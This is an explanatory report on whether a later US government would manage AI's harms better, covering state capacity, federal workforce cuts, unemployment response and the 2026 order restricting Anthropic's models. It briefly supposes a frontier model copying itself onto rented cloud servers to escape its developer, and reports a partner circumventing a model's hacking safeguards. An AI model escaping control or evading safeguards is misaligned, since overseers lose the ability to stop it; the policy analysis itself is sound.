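# Will a future US government handle AI's social problems better than the current one?

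## What is being asked, and what state capacity means

In debates about artificial intelligence (AI), delay means any deliberate slowing of work on the most capable models (frontier AI), from a wait of a few weeks between models to a pause of years. Some developers of these models now want a form of delay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), head of the AI company Anthropic, called for slower progress so that work on preventing harm can keep up. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues want far more delay. In their scenario "AI 2040: Plan A", which Kokotajlo discusses in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the United States and China strike a verified deal. Superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best human experts in nearly every field, then arrives in 2040 instead of within a few years.

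One political argument for delay is that a later US government might cope with AI better than the present one, so it would be safer for the hardest problems to arrive then. Advocates of delay do not always defend this claim. Kokotajlo told Lawfare's *Scaling Laws* podcast that the 2040 scenario "just sort of assumes the government does what we recommend". Axios' *First look* (2026), reporting his group's call for a slowdown, noted that the group faces a gridlocked Congress. The political argument for delay holds only if the government's ability to act improves during the wait, and improves faster than the problems grow.

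### What only a government can do

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) identify the main dangers as biological and cyber attacks, disruption of the labour market, loss of human control over AI systems, and the erosion of checks on power. Companies can do a lot about these dangers through how they train and test models, but some remedies require the power to tax, give orders, or place legal limits on the state itself.

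- Job losses: a government can tax AI companies or capital gains and pay long-term income support, an option that Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, considers necessary if AI permanently lowers the demand for labour.
- Cyberattacks: it can block the release of a model that makes such attacks too easy, or reverse a release.
- Biological misuse: it can compel every developer of large models, including the unwilling ones, to submit to outside tests for biological weapons risk.
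- Loss of control: it can order cloud companies to shut down a model that has copied itself onto their machines, a case that Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, use to work out which legal powers a state would need.
- Concentrated power: it can make its own autonomous weapons answerable to court orders and legislation.

Amodei, who proposes the testing, blocking and weapons rules as well as the income support, runs Anthropic, which some of these proposals would bind. Critics have accused the company of regulatory capture, meaning that it seeks rules that suit it. Whether or not they are right, no company can levy a tax or ban a competitor's product.

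### State capacity

The term "state capacity" comes from political scientists, economic historians and development economists who wanted to explain why rich countries tend to have large, effective states and poor countries weak ones (Lindsey 2021, *State Capacity*). They usually define it as a state's ability to collect taxes, keep order and provide public goods. Covid-19 showed that wealth and competence don't always go together, since the United States and western Europe failed to contain the virus while several poorer countries in East Asia did much better.

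In *State Capacity and American Power*, the political scientist David Lewis (2026) defines state capacity more briefly as "the ability of governments to do what their citizens ask them to do". Lewis adds that states with high capacity anticipate problems and give elected officials more and better options.

In *The Secular Decline of the American State*, the law professor Ganesh Sitaraman (2025) divides the strength of the American state into four elements.

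1. Rationality: officials decide by reason and law, and not by cronyism, corruption or a leader's whims.
2. Delivery: the state provides things that improve people's lives, from health care and clean water to physical security.
3. Regulation: it stops private actors from harming one another through violence, fraud, exploitation and the like.
4. Evolution: it can reform its own institutions as technologies, populations and needs change.

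Sitaraman writes of the last element that "a state that cannot adapt declines by definition." This element may matter most to the question of delay, because AI changes what a government has to deliver and regulate, and waiting for a better government makes sense only if the institutions can change too.

State capacity here means a government's ability to carry out what it decides to do, through its staff, money, information, systems and legal procedures. This is narrower than Lewis's wording, because a government that efficiently does something its citizens hate still has capacity. A cut in staff does not by itself show that capacity has fallen, because that depends on whether the work still gets done. Some conservatives argue that a smaller and more restricted administrative state would work better and have more legitimacy, though Sitaraman disputes this.

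### Will, authority and judgment

Political will is whether leaders want to act on a problem. Legal authority is the power to act that statutes and the Constitution give officials. Judgment is whether leaders choose well. People often say "the government can't handle AI" to mean that it lacks one or more of these.

The hypothetical case of an escaped model shows how these strengths differ. An unreleased frontier model copies itself out of its developer's systems and onto rented cloud computers, and four imagined governments each have one strength and lack the rest.

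A government with only capacity has engineers who can find the copies within hours and staff who have rehearsed a shutdown. But no law lets them give a cloud company an order, the president thinks the matter is the developer's business, and the advisers mistake it for a glitch. A government with only political will has a president who promises on television to stop the model but demands a remedy that would not work. No statute backs the demand, and nobody in the government knows where the copies are. A government with only legal authority has an emergency shutdown statute, but nobody in office wants to use it, they have misread the danger, and they have no technical staff to carry out a shutdown. A government with only judgment has senior officials who understand exactly what would stop the model but decide that stopping it is not worth a fight with the industry, which they could not have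 won anyway.

Real governments are mixed cases. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocated steps similar to Anthropic's decision to let outside evaluators work inside the company. That advocacy is a sign of will, but it doesn't compel anyone, and Amodei goes on to outline legislation that would include embedded evaluators.

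The opposite gap, between a law and its execution, is familiar outside AI and could affect an AI statute too. Lewis cites President Biden's promise of 500,000 electric vehicle chargers by 2030, only seven of which had been built by the fourth year of his term. The Niskanen Center, a think tank, describes elected leaders who pass laws and then find that "the rudder is loose from the helm".

Britain, for example, plans for national emergencies under rules that direct attention away from the danger. The government assessed all 23 of its national response capabilities in 2026, but its National Security Risk Assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and any risk that officials rate as less likely than once in 100,000 years. Mengesha and colleagues object that advanced AI poses this sort of novel and uncertain risk. They add that an influenza pandemic topped the British risk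 register from 2008 to 2020, but that the preparations did not allow for the symptomless spread of Covid-19.

Capacity and judgment overlap somewhat. Sitaraman counts rationality as an element of capacity, and officials who decide by reason should make better decisions on average, though they can follow every procedure and still be wrong.

Political will can change much faster than the rest. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith calls it the first and most central bottleneck to serious restraint, and expects that it might shift dramatically once AI affects more people's lives. A commenter on the LessWrong post *The 2028 presidential primaries could be crucial for AI* argues that a president who came to see AI as a threat to their own family's survival would tend to act against it. That may be right, but a president's change of mind would not give the government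 trained inspectors.

### Why a more capable government need not be a safer one

A government can use capacity for almost anything, including speeding up AI or using it against its own citizens. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, draw on Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's theory of the "narrow corridor", which holds that liberty survives only where the state and society keep each other in balance. A country leaves the corridor when its state is too weak to keep order or protect rights, or strong enough to suppress society. Bullock and colleagues think that AI as able as people at all decision-making tasks could push a country out in either direction.

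Bullock and colleagues argue that AI could make the state too strong by making laws easier to enforce. Many laws are tolerable because officials enforce them loosely. If officials use AI to monitor every camera feed continuously, they can punish every minor infraction, and rules that legislators wrote expecting loose enforcement become oppressive. The paper gives a small example from 2022, when the US road safety regulator secured a recall of Tesla's self-driving software because it rolled slowly through stop signs, as human drivers routinely do at empty intersections.

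A worse possibility is that AI could replace soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse unlawful orders. Chan and colleagues warn that automating key state functions would reduce how much human support anyone needs to seize or hold power, and Amodei has the same worry about automated drone armies.

Sitaraman would answer that a state must have power before that power can be constrained. James Madison likewise wrote that a government must first be able to control the governed and then be obliged to control itself. Sitaraman's definition of capacity also includes a safeguard that the narrower definition lacks, because a lawless state fails the rationality element however efficient it is. So the claim that a later government will "respond better" has to mean that it will have more capacity, have the will and authority to use that capacity on the right problems, and stay under the law while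 doing so.

### Relative capacity

Relative capacity is state capacity (C) divided by the size and speed of the problems a government must handle (P). It rises only while C grows faster than P, so it can fall even while a government hires, spends and improves.

Suppose an agency has 200 people to test 20 frontier models a year, and its budget and staff grow by 10 percent a year for four years.

| Illustrative case | Testers | Models to test each year | Testers per model |
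|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 200 | 20 | 10 |
| Four years on, models up 30 percent a year | 293 | 57 | about 5 |
| Four years on, models up 5 percent a year | 293 | 24 | about 12 |

If the number of models grows fast, the agency ends up with almost 50% more staff but half as many testers per model. If the number grows slowly, the same hiring leaves it better staffed than before. A delay might slow that growth, which would help even a government that never improved. With no hiring, 200 testers would work out to about 8 per model under slow growth and fewer than 4 under fast growth.

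That compares two worlds on the same date, but the political case for delay usually compares them at the same level of AI. The same model, dangerous enough to need a serious public response, could arrive in 2028 or, with delay, in 2035, and the government in office at the time would have to deal with it. If state capacity has shrunk by 2035, a weaker government would face the problem because of the delay.

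Federal history offers a rough parallel. Lewis reports that inflation-adjusted federal spending rose from $733 billion in 1960 to $5.5 trillion in 2025, while federal civilian employment rose 26 percent, from 2.3 million to 2.9 million. Spending measures what the government takes on, not how hard its problems are, and Lewis attributes part of the gap to higher productivity and to work moving to contractors and state governments. Lindsey argues more broadly that, starting in the 1960s and 1970s, demands on American government grew just as changes in ideas and institutions weakened its ability to meet them.

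Speed matters as well as size. Amodei points out that Congress can take several years to act, long enough for AI to go from an amusing toy to something like "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". Forethought's *The AI Adoption Gap* says the federal government is falling behind the private sector in using AI, which would leave it less able to respond.

The gap will differ from one problem to another. Chan and colleagues expect that attack and defence in largely digital fields such as cybersecurity could both move at the speed of AI. In biology, defence is slower than attack, because a virus spreads by itself while someone has to manufacture vaccines and give them to people one at a time. Mengesha and colleagues, in a small pilot, judged that existing institutions could improvise part of the response to biological and cyber crises, but much less of the response to loss of control or concentrated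 power. They rated only 13 of 65 government capabilities, each at most twice, so the result is tentative. It is compatible with the worry about vaccines, because a health agency may know what to do in an outbreak and still be too slow.

### The argument in four premises

Written out, the political case for delay looks like this.

1. How AI turns out depends heavily on the government's response.
2. A later US government will respond better than the present one would.
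3. The problem will not outgrow that improvement during the delay.
4. The delay will not do harm that offsets the gain.

Therefore delay is safer.

Premise 1 has wide support among people who work on AI. Amodei writes that the risks depend on the people who build AI and on "the societies that govern it". A skeptic could argue that the technical difficulty of controlling AI, or China's behaviour, will decide the outcome whatever Washington does. The sections "What the federal government can do now" and "How Washington has acted on AI so far" bear on this premise and give the baseline that a later government would have to beat.

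Premise 2 compares two governments facing the same problem. It is harder to defend if Sitaraman is right that the decline of the American state is "secular", meaning that it continues whichever party governs. It is easier to defend if the decline is specific to one president, or if one party rebuilds what the other takes apart. "The case that American state capacity is in long-term decline" and "The case that state capacity will recover" cover that dispute, and "How long a delay would have to last to reach a better government" covers the timing.

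Premise 3 is about relative capacity, and "Whether AI will strengthen or weaken the government" is the main test of it. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) gives a reason to doubt the premise. Better algorithms keep reducing the computing power needed for a given level of AI, by a factor of 3 to 60 a year on the estimates Barnett cites. Governments can monitor huge data centres but would struggle to monitor training runs on small, scattered clusters, and Barnett considers the release of a catastrophically dangerous model almost impossible to reverse. A future government could therefore be willing and well staffed but no longer have the means to restrain AI. A delay that also restricted research on algorithms would slow the fall in required computing power, though Carlsmith thinks such research is much harder to police than chips.

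Premise 4 is about the drawbacks of waiting. Carlsmith, who supports restraint on balance, lists four: people keep dying of conditions that advanced AI might cure, other catastrophes remain possible in the meantime, the means of enforcing restraint may concentrate power, and democracies may lose ground to authoritarian states. "How long a delay would have to last to reach a better government" and "Why a delay depends on the government that imposes it" discuss issues relevant to these drawbacks. "What the evidence supports" considers the four premises together.

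The argument works only if all four premises hold, so someone could find each one more likely than not and still doubt the argument. For example, if they gave the premises chances of 90, 60, 60 and 70 percent, each assuming the earlier ones were true, the chance of all four holding would be about 23 percent. These numbers are only illustrative, and premises about "better" and "worse" can hold to different degrees.

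That would not defeat the case for delay, which has other possible benefits. The main one is time for technical safety research, which can go ahead under a mediocre government. Carlsmith's rough calculation uses a background death rate of 0.75 percent a year for individuals and a 0.1 percent yearly chance of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI, and generously assumes that safe superintelligence would remove both. Another year of delay is then worth it if research during that year lowers the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. Carlsmith thinks this reduction would be quite easy to achieve for some years, though maybe not for decades. The calculation does not depend on Premise 2, but it does assume that the delay starts and stops at sensible moments and has no side effects, which would demand a lot of whoever is in charge.

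## What the federal government can do now

Premise 2 of the case for delay is that a later government will respond to AI better than the present one would, so we need to know what the present one can do. In late 2026 the federal civilian workforce is about 11 percent smaller than when President Trump returned to office in January 2025. Staff losses at the offices that matter for AI range from almost none to far more than 11 percent.

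### Staff and departures

The federal government had 2,017,021 civilian employees in September 2026, according to *Workforce Size & Composition* from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency. OPM warns that some Department of War records are missing. Its *Workforce Changes* puts the net loss since 20 January 2025 at 258,108 employees. According to Lewis, federal employment is back to levels last seen in 1966.

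Most of the staff loss came in 2025, and most of those who left did so voluntarily, at least on paper. Under the Deferred Resignation Program, employees who agreed to leave by the end of September 2025 (or December, if they could retire) stopped working and kept full pay until then. OPM counts 141,084 people who took the offer. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, reports in *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026) that nearly 378,000 people left 22 large agencies during 2025 and about 127,000 joined. About 83 percent of those who left resigned or retired, and only about 2 percent lost their jobs in formal layoffs.

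Employees mostly chose for themselves whether to leave, so agencies had limited control over which skills they lost. Agencies did cancel some deferred resignations to avoid critical vacancies. The table gives GAO's figures for agencies that would probably help respond to AI's social problems.

| Agency | Likely role in an AI response | Dec. 2024 | Jan. 2026 | Change | Hired in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
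| Labor | Job statistics, unemployment insurance | 14,504 | 11,155 | −23.1% | 285 |
| Treasury | Taxes, direct payments | 117,063 | 86,461 | −26.1% | 3,939 |
| Commerce | Testing AI models | 48,804 | 41,606 | −14.7% | 3,698 |
| Health and Human Services | Outbreaks, vaccines | 93,035 | 74,795 | −19.6% | 2,884 |
| Homeland Security | Cyber defence | 231,337 | 229,342 | −0.9% | 25,728 |
| National Science Foundation | Research funding | 1,719 | 1,161 | −32.5% | 41 |
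| OPM | Federal hiring rules | 3,037 | 2,006 | −33.9% | 195 |
| All 22 agencies | | 2,268,585 | 2,012,614 | −11.3% | 127,360 |

Homeland Security barely shrank because the hiring freeze exempted immigration enforcement, national security and public safety. In July 2026, OPM, which would have to organise any large rehiring, was still looking for more cuts to its own staff (Heckman, 2026, *OPM shrinks its workforce by a third, seeks further staffing cuts*).

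Departures have since returned to about the usual rate, according to Haddad's (2026) analysis of OPM records up to August, *The Federal Government Has Hired One Food Inspector This Year*. Permanent hiring rose from about 7,000 a month between January and April to 11,000 to 13,000 a month from May, but was still about a quarter below normal for the year so far.

Some agencies and occupations are faring worse than the averages, though. Of the two dozen agencies that usually do most federal hiring, only the Justice Department and NASA are at or above their normal level. The tax service lost 31 percent of its tax examiners in 2025 and has hired 822 this year, but all except one are temporary or on fixed terms. Government attorneys are quitting at nearly twice their highest rate before 2025. Haddad also found that 65 of 118 large groups of staff who share an occupation and an agency have shrunk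 by at least a tenth since January 2025.

*Agencies backfilled 20,600 employees who left government under the deferred resignation programs* (Newhouse, 2026) reports an analysis that put the number of replacements at 20,600. OPM disputed the findings, saying that about 85 percent of the departures had not led to a replacement. Both figures can be right, because 20,600 is about 15 percent of the 141,084 departures. Nobody seems to know how many of the new hires are returning former employees, and GAO could not tell from its data.

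The administration wants more technical staff. In August, OPM issued guidance that told agencies to make tech recruiting central and set a goal that at least 33 percent of outside hires be early in their careers (Newhouse, 2026, *OPM tells agencies to put tech recruiting at the center*). By November, the transportation secretary and OPM's director were pitching federal careers to students at Texas Christian University, but young workers' interest in federal jobs was waning (Newhouse, 2026, *OPM’s federal hiring push runs up against young workers’ waning interest*).

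### The administration's reasons and the savings

The administration presents the cuts as a way to make government cheaper and more answerable to voters. The stated aim of the February 2025 executive order behind many of them was to eliminate "waste, bloat, and insularity". The administration also argues that career officials who are hard to dismiss can obstruct the programme voters elected a president to carry out. If that is right, a smaller and more responsive civil service could have more capacity in the sense used here, because it would do more of what leaders decide.

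The savings are harder to measure. The Department of Government Efficiency, the White House team that drove the early cuts, claimed by October 2025 to have saved $214 billion by cutting staff and cancelling contracts, grants and leases. Its public list had contained serious errors, including an $8 million contract entered as $8 billion. Total federal spending still rose in fiscal 2025, to about $7 trillion, because most of it goes on benefits, health care, defence and interest.

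If, for illustration, each departed employee cost $120,000 a year in pay and benefits, having 258,108 fewer employees would save the government about $31 billion a year, or less than half of one percent of federal spending. The net savings would be lower if agencies paid contractors to do some of the work, or if a smaller IRS collected less tax.

Some services improved while staff numbers fell. The Department of Veterans Affairs decided about 3 million disability claims in fiscal 2025, a record, and cut its backlog by more than a third. Haddad finds that about 2,600 of the department's claims examiners have left since January 2025 and that it has hired only 19. Better software and overtime may have made up for the lost staff, or the harm may come later.

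Critics object partly to how the administration made the cuts. CBPP's *Administration’s Radical Personnel Cuts Bypassed Congress and Lacked Transparency*, from a left-leaning budget think tank, points out that the president's own 2026 budget proposed to shrink the federal workforce by about 6 percent. The administration had cut it by nearly 10 percent by November 2025, although Congress had already funded the staff to carry out that year's programmes. CBPP adds that the administration published too little about where the cuts fell for outsiders to assess the effects during 2025.

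### The bodies an AI response would rely on

Federal News Network's October commentary *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026) links these cuts directly to AI and argues that collective action on AI must include rebuilding the government's expertise, starting now. The claim is easier to test for individual offices than for the government as a whole.

The federal government tests frontier AI models for dangerous capabilities through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. The administration has renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though the older name is still common. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts its budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of what its British counterpart gets. IFP, a Washington think tank, counts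 about $15 million for fiscal 2026, including part of a loan from a federal technology fund. IFP estimates that even a minimal center, able to run basic evaluations and write baseline standards, would need $26 million a year.

Officials in Congress and the White House agree that this is too little. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, thinks CAISI probably needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Obernolte at a January hearing that it "can certainly benefit from more resources", as FedScoop (2026) reported. In June, Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that a House committee had approved Obernolte's bill to write the center into law and authorise its funding. Congress would still have to appropriate the money separately.

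Leadership has been a worse problem than money. In April 2026 the administration hired a CAISI director and dismissed them within days. The replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reported that Arvind Raman, who runs CAISI's parent institute, would fill in, and he was still doing both jobs in November. The center has also stopped publishing its research. In June, Senator Budd's office (2026) wrote to two White House officials about reports that CAISI had been told to stop releasing its test results.

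In October the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House. A White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department made it necessary to bring CAISI's leadership closer to where AI decisions are made, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). That is a reasonable aim, and ABC News found people who think the change could bring the center more prominence and money. Others fear that political staff will soften or suppress findings that the industry dislikes. Outsiders can't easily judge who is right while the findings stay secret.

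The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) is the main civilian agency for dealing with cyberattacks. It defends federal civilian networks and helps the companies that run power grids, pipelines and hospitals defend theirs. CISA went from about 3,400 employees to about 2,400 during 2025, on a budget of roughly $3 billion. The table above doesn't show this loss of nearly a third because CISA is part of Homeland Security, where immigration hiring offset it. The White House said it wanted CISA to concentrate on its core mission and drop work on misinformation, which it regarded as censorship. CISA still does that core work. For example, Federal News Network reported in October 2026 that CISA had given other agencies only days to fix critical flaws in PHP, a widely used web programming language.

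If AI destroyed jobs, the Labor Department would matter most. It oversees the state offices that pay unemployment benefits, and it contains the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), which produces the unemployment rate. The department lost 3,679 people in 2025 and hired 285. BLS had close to 2,000 staff in 2025, according to *Firing a Chief Statistician* (Lemieux 2025), an article in a journal of the libertarian Cato Institute. BLS's budget had fallen by 12 percent over the previous decade, and the administration proposed cutting it by a further 8 percent.

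The commentary's charge therefore fits CISA and the Labor Department well. It fits CAISI less well, because the center never had much money to lose and its troubles are mostly turnover and secrecy. The figures also don't show whether the people who left had the expertise needed in an AI emergency. A single missing skill might matter more than the total. In the small pilot by Mengesha and colleagues, some loss-of-control scenarios depended on 12 of the 13 capabilities rated, with no substitutes, so a government that lacked any one of those 12 would fail in those scenarios.

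### A sudden rise in unemployment

Suppose, as an illustration, that AI agents take over so much office work that 3 million Americans lose their jobs within six months, about 500,000 a month. The government would have to notice the job losses, pass a law and get money to people.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics is the agency mainly responsible for detecting job losses. Each month it asks businesses how many people they employ and asks about 60,000 households who is working. By chance alone, the business survey can miss the true monthly change in jobs by 136,000 in either direction. A loss of 500,000 jobs a month would still be clear, but a loss of 50,000 a month, or 600,000 a year, could go undetected for a long time. Neither survey is designed to establish whether AI caused the losses.

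The first figures are also provisional. Lemieux reports that 30 to 40 percent of businesses return the survey a month or two late, and that the response rate fell from 60 to 43 percent in a decade. On 1 August 2025 BLS cut its estimates of job growth from 144,000 to 19,000 for May and from 147,000 to 14,000 for June. Officials had already boasted about the earlier figures, which the revisions lowered by a total of 258,000 jobs.

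President Trump fired the BLS commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, the same day, and wrote that the numbers were "RIGGED in order to make the Republicans, and ME, look bad." Lemieux thinks rigging is very unlikely and presents no evidence of it. The commissioner is not normally involved directly in the monthly report, and rigging it would require many of the bureau's staff to conspire. Late replies and sampling error explain the revisions better. Lemieux worries that the next commissioner now has a reason to avoid bad news, and that people may stop believing the data.

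This could matter a great deal with AI. If BLS announced a sharp rise in unemployment, the president's opponents might assume that the truth was worse, and if it announced a small rise, perhaps nobody would act. Private figures, such as those from the payroll company ADP, would help a little, though Lemieux notes that private estimates often rely on official statistics. Official data can also be missing altogether. BLS did not collect the October 2025 household survey because of the government shutdown, so no official unemployment rate exists for that month.

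Officials would have one faster signal, because states report new claims for unemployment benefits every week. In a normal week, about 220,000 people file. The imagined layoffs would add roughly 115,000 a week, an increase of about half, if everyone who lost a job applied. But some people wouldn't apply, and others wouldn't be eligible. Ordinary unemployment insurance excludes most freelancers. It also excludes graduates who never find a first job, who might be among the first people AI affects.

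Most states pay unemployment benefits for up to 26 weeks, and a federal programme called Extended Benefits adds more weeks when a state's unemployment rate gets high enough. One common trigger is a rate of 6.5 percent. If unemployment started at 4.5 percent and 3 million more people became unemployed, the rate would rise to a little over 6 percent, so the extra weeks would not start in many states. Congress used to fund a separate programme for workers who lost their jobs to foreign trade, which is the closest model for helping workers who lose their jobs to AI, but it stopped accepting new groups of workers in July 2022. Congress would have to pass a new law to provide anything more generous.

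Congress can act quickly in a crisis. President Trump declared a national emergency over Covid-19 on 13 March 2020, and two weeks later he signed the CARES Act, a relief law worth about $2 trillion that the Senate had passed 96 to 0. But the cause of that crisis was obvious, almost every district suffered at once, and both parties expected the problem to be temporary. If many jobs disappeared as AI spread, legislators would probably argue for months about whether AI was to blame and whether the jobs would come back.

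Then the money has to reach people, which went poorly in 2020. New unemployment claims jumped from about 200,000 a week to more than 6 million. The previous record was 695,000, in 1982. The federal government relies on 53 systems to pay unemployment benefits. The states, the District of Columbia and two territories each run their own, with their own rules, and many used computer code that was decades old. For each claim, a state has to confirm who the claimant is, look up past wages, ask the employer why the job ended and work out the payment.

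Congress wanted to replace workers' full wages, but many states could not recalculate benefits person by person, so it settled on a flat supplement of $600 a week, which gave most recipients more than they had earned at work. The same law created a new benefit for freelancers and others the ordinary system leaves out. The Labor Department's inspector general found that states took an average of 38 days after the law passed to start paying the new benefit. California fell so far behind that in September 2020 it stopped taking new claims for two weeks, with a backlog of about 1.6 million cases.

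Paying people quickly also meant checking their claims less carefully. For most of 2020, applicants for the freelancers' benefit could certify their own eligibility without documents, so criminals applied with stolen identities. Congress's auditors later estimated that 11 to 15 percent of all pandemic unemployment payments, or $100 billion to $135 billion, were fraudulent. Still, the programmes delivered well over $700 billion to people, most of whom were entitled to it, and poverty fell in 2020 by measures that count benefits and relief payments as income.

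The imagined AI shock would add 115,000 unemployment claims a week, a tiny number compared with 2020, and most states could probably process them. But after 26 weeks the benefits would run out, and the jobs would not have returned. Unemployment insurance supports people between jobs, and no federal agency has a working system for paying people whose occupation has disappeared.

Treasury offers the best alternative for supporting displaced workers quickly. In April 2020 it used tax records to send relief payments directly to bank accounts, and more than 80 million people received them within 19 days of the law passing. However, tax records show last year's earnings rather than recent job losses, so the payments would go to many people who did not need them. Treasury has also lost a quarter of its staff since those 2020 payments.

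Funding to improve state systems has also been unreliable. Congress provided $2 billion in 2021 to modernise them and fight fraud. In 2023, after the House majority had changed, Congress took back $1 billion of it in a law President Biden signed.

### Why the vaccine programme did better

That same year, the same government ran one of the most successful public programmes in decades. The Trump administration announced Operation Warp Speed on 15 May 2020 to develop vaccines against Covid-19, and regulators authorised the first one on 11 December, less than seven months later. The fastest vaccine before that, for mumps, had taken about four years to develop.

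Officials spent money to save time. They backed several vaccines of different types so that one failure would not end the effort. They paid companies to build production lines and make doses before the trials finished, accepting that they might throw the doses away. They also promised to buy hundreds of millions of doses, which removed the commercial risk. A small team from the health department and the military ran the programme and could settle disputes between agencies quickly.

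Warp Speed also had advantages that officials cannot count on. Scientists had worked on messenger RNA vaccines for many years, a few capable companies did most of the work, and the goal was easy to check. Once the programme depended on states and local clinics, it slowed too. Officials had aimed to vaccinate 20 million people by the end of December 2020 and reached about 3 million.

The federal government does well when it can set a clear target and pay a few strong organisations to meet it, as in Operation Warp Speed. It does badly when dozens of old administrative systems have to change at once, as with unemployment insurance. Buying better cyber defences or commissioning tests of dangerous models would be more like the first kind of task, and supporting millions of displaced workers would be more like the second.

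The government has to maintain the capacity it used for Warp Speed. The health department, which helped run that program, lost about a fifth of its staff in 2025. That August, it began to wind down 22 messenger RNA vaccine projects worth about $500 million. Its secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., argued that these vaccines do not protect well against upper-airway infections, but many vaccine scientists disagreed. If AI made it easier to engineer a virus, the country might need those projects, because messenger RNA vaccines are among the quickest to redesign.

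### What nobody can measure

All these staff figures leave out contractors, who do a large share of federal work. If a contractor takes over a departing employee's work, the count falls even though the work continues, and it doesn't fall further if the agency also cancels the contract. Two agencies, the Small Business Administration and the US Agency for International Development (USAID), gave GAO no data. OPM's records show that USAID's staff fell from 4,895 to 258.

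The biggest gap is in information about performance. The government normally surveys its employees every year about their managers, their resources and how well their office does its job. OPM did not run the survey in 2025, saying it needed to revise the questions to match the administration's priorities. Lewis calls the survey federal managers' main tool for evaluating management, and says the administration also eliminated the OPM staff who measured agency performance.

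A survey in 2026 or later cannot fully fill this gap. Many of the people who left in 2025 would have answered that year's survey, and their answers might have shown whether the cuts removed idle offices or essential ones. Researchers can compare 2024 with later years, but the staff will be a different group, and if morale looks better, that may be because unhappy employees left.

Public data on the workforce had been improving. In January 2026 OPM launched a website with monthly figures on hiring and departures, which made much of the analysis above possible, and in May it added a tool for custom tables. But on 1 December it disabled two of its public dashboards. OPM said this was a precaution while it reviewed the underlying data and how much of it the public could access (Heckman 2026, *OPM pulls federal workforce data from website to assess ‘extent’ of information*).

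## How Washington has acted on AI so far

Staff and budgets only roughly predict how a government will act when a dangerous model appears. The Trump administration faced that situation in June 2026, when it made one AI company withdraw two models and got another company to hold one back. It was willing to act and had enough experts to test one model at a time. But its legal authority was doubtful in the first case, and it had none in the second.

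### From deregulation to intervention

In January 2025, at the start of his second term, President Trump revoked President Biden's order requiring developers of powerful AI models to share their safety test results with the government. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for further cuts to regulation. The administration wanted American companies to stay ahead of Chinese ones and thought heavy rules would slow them down. But the plan also assigned the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to test frontier models for national security risks.

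The administration and its allies in Congress also tried to stop the states from regulating AI. Republicans put a ten-year ban on state AI rules into a budget bill, and the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). The Action Plan then proposed to withhold broadband money from states with "burdensome" AI laws. In November, House leaders tried to add a ban to the annual defence bill. Trump backed them, asking for "one Federal Standard instead of a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes", but that failed too. In December he signed an order that told the Commerce Department to list burdensome state laws and raised the possibility of using federal grants as leverage. A president can sue states and withhold some grants, but only Congress can replace their laws with a national standard, and it would not pass one.

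The mood in the White House changed after Anthropic announced Mythos in early April 2026. The model was so good at finding flaws in software that the company thought it too dangerous to release widely. Some officials started to talk about regulating AI models as the government regulates drugs. *If the administration panics at every AI advance* (2026), a Washington Examiner article by a Cato Institute analyst, objected that a government that responds to each new capability with heavier rules doesn't really have a policy.

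*Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House planned to sign an AI executive order in late May, abruptly postponed it, and issued a nearly identical one on 2 June. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary scheme in which developers could let the government examine their most capable models for up to 30 days before anyone else outside the company got access. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, notes that the May draft had allowed up to 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14.

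### The order to Anthropic

Ten days later, on Friday 12 June, the administration compelled Anthropic to restrict access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, at 5:21 pm Eastern time. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter barred all foreign nationals from using the models, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The two are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has safeguards meant to keep ordinary users from using its hacking skills. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it cut off everyone. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) was running a script that queried Fable 5 about once a minute. It first failed at 9:59 pm, less than five hours after the letter arrived.

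*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out the two sides' conflicting accounts of why this happened. David Sacks, the White House's former lead adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government (reportedly Amazon) had shown how to get around Fable's safeguards, that this made a working cyber weapon available, and that Anthropic refused either to fix the flaw or to withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the method revealed only a few minor software flaws that were already known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find them. Anthropic had a commercial reason to play the problem down, and Sacks had previously called the company "woke" and "leftist". The letter contained no details of the danger, so outsiders could not check either account.

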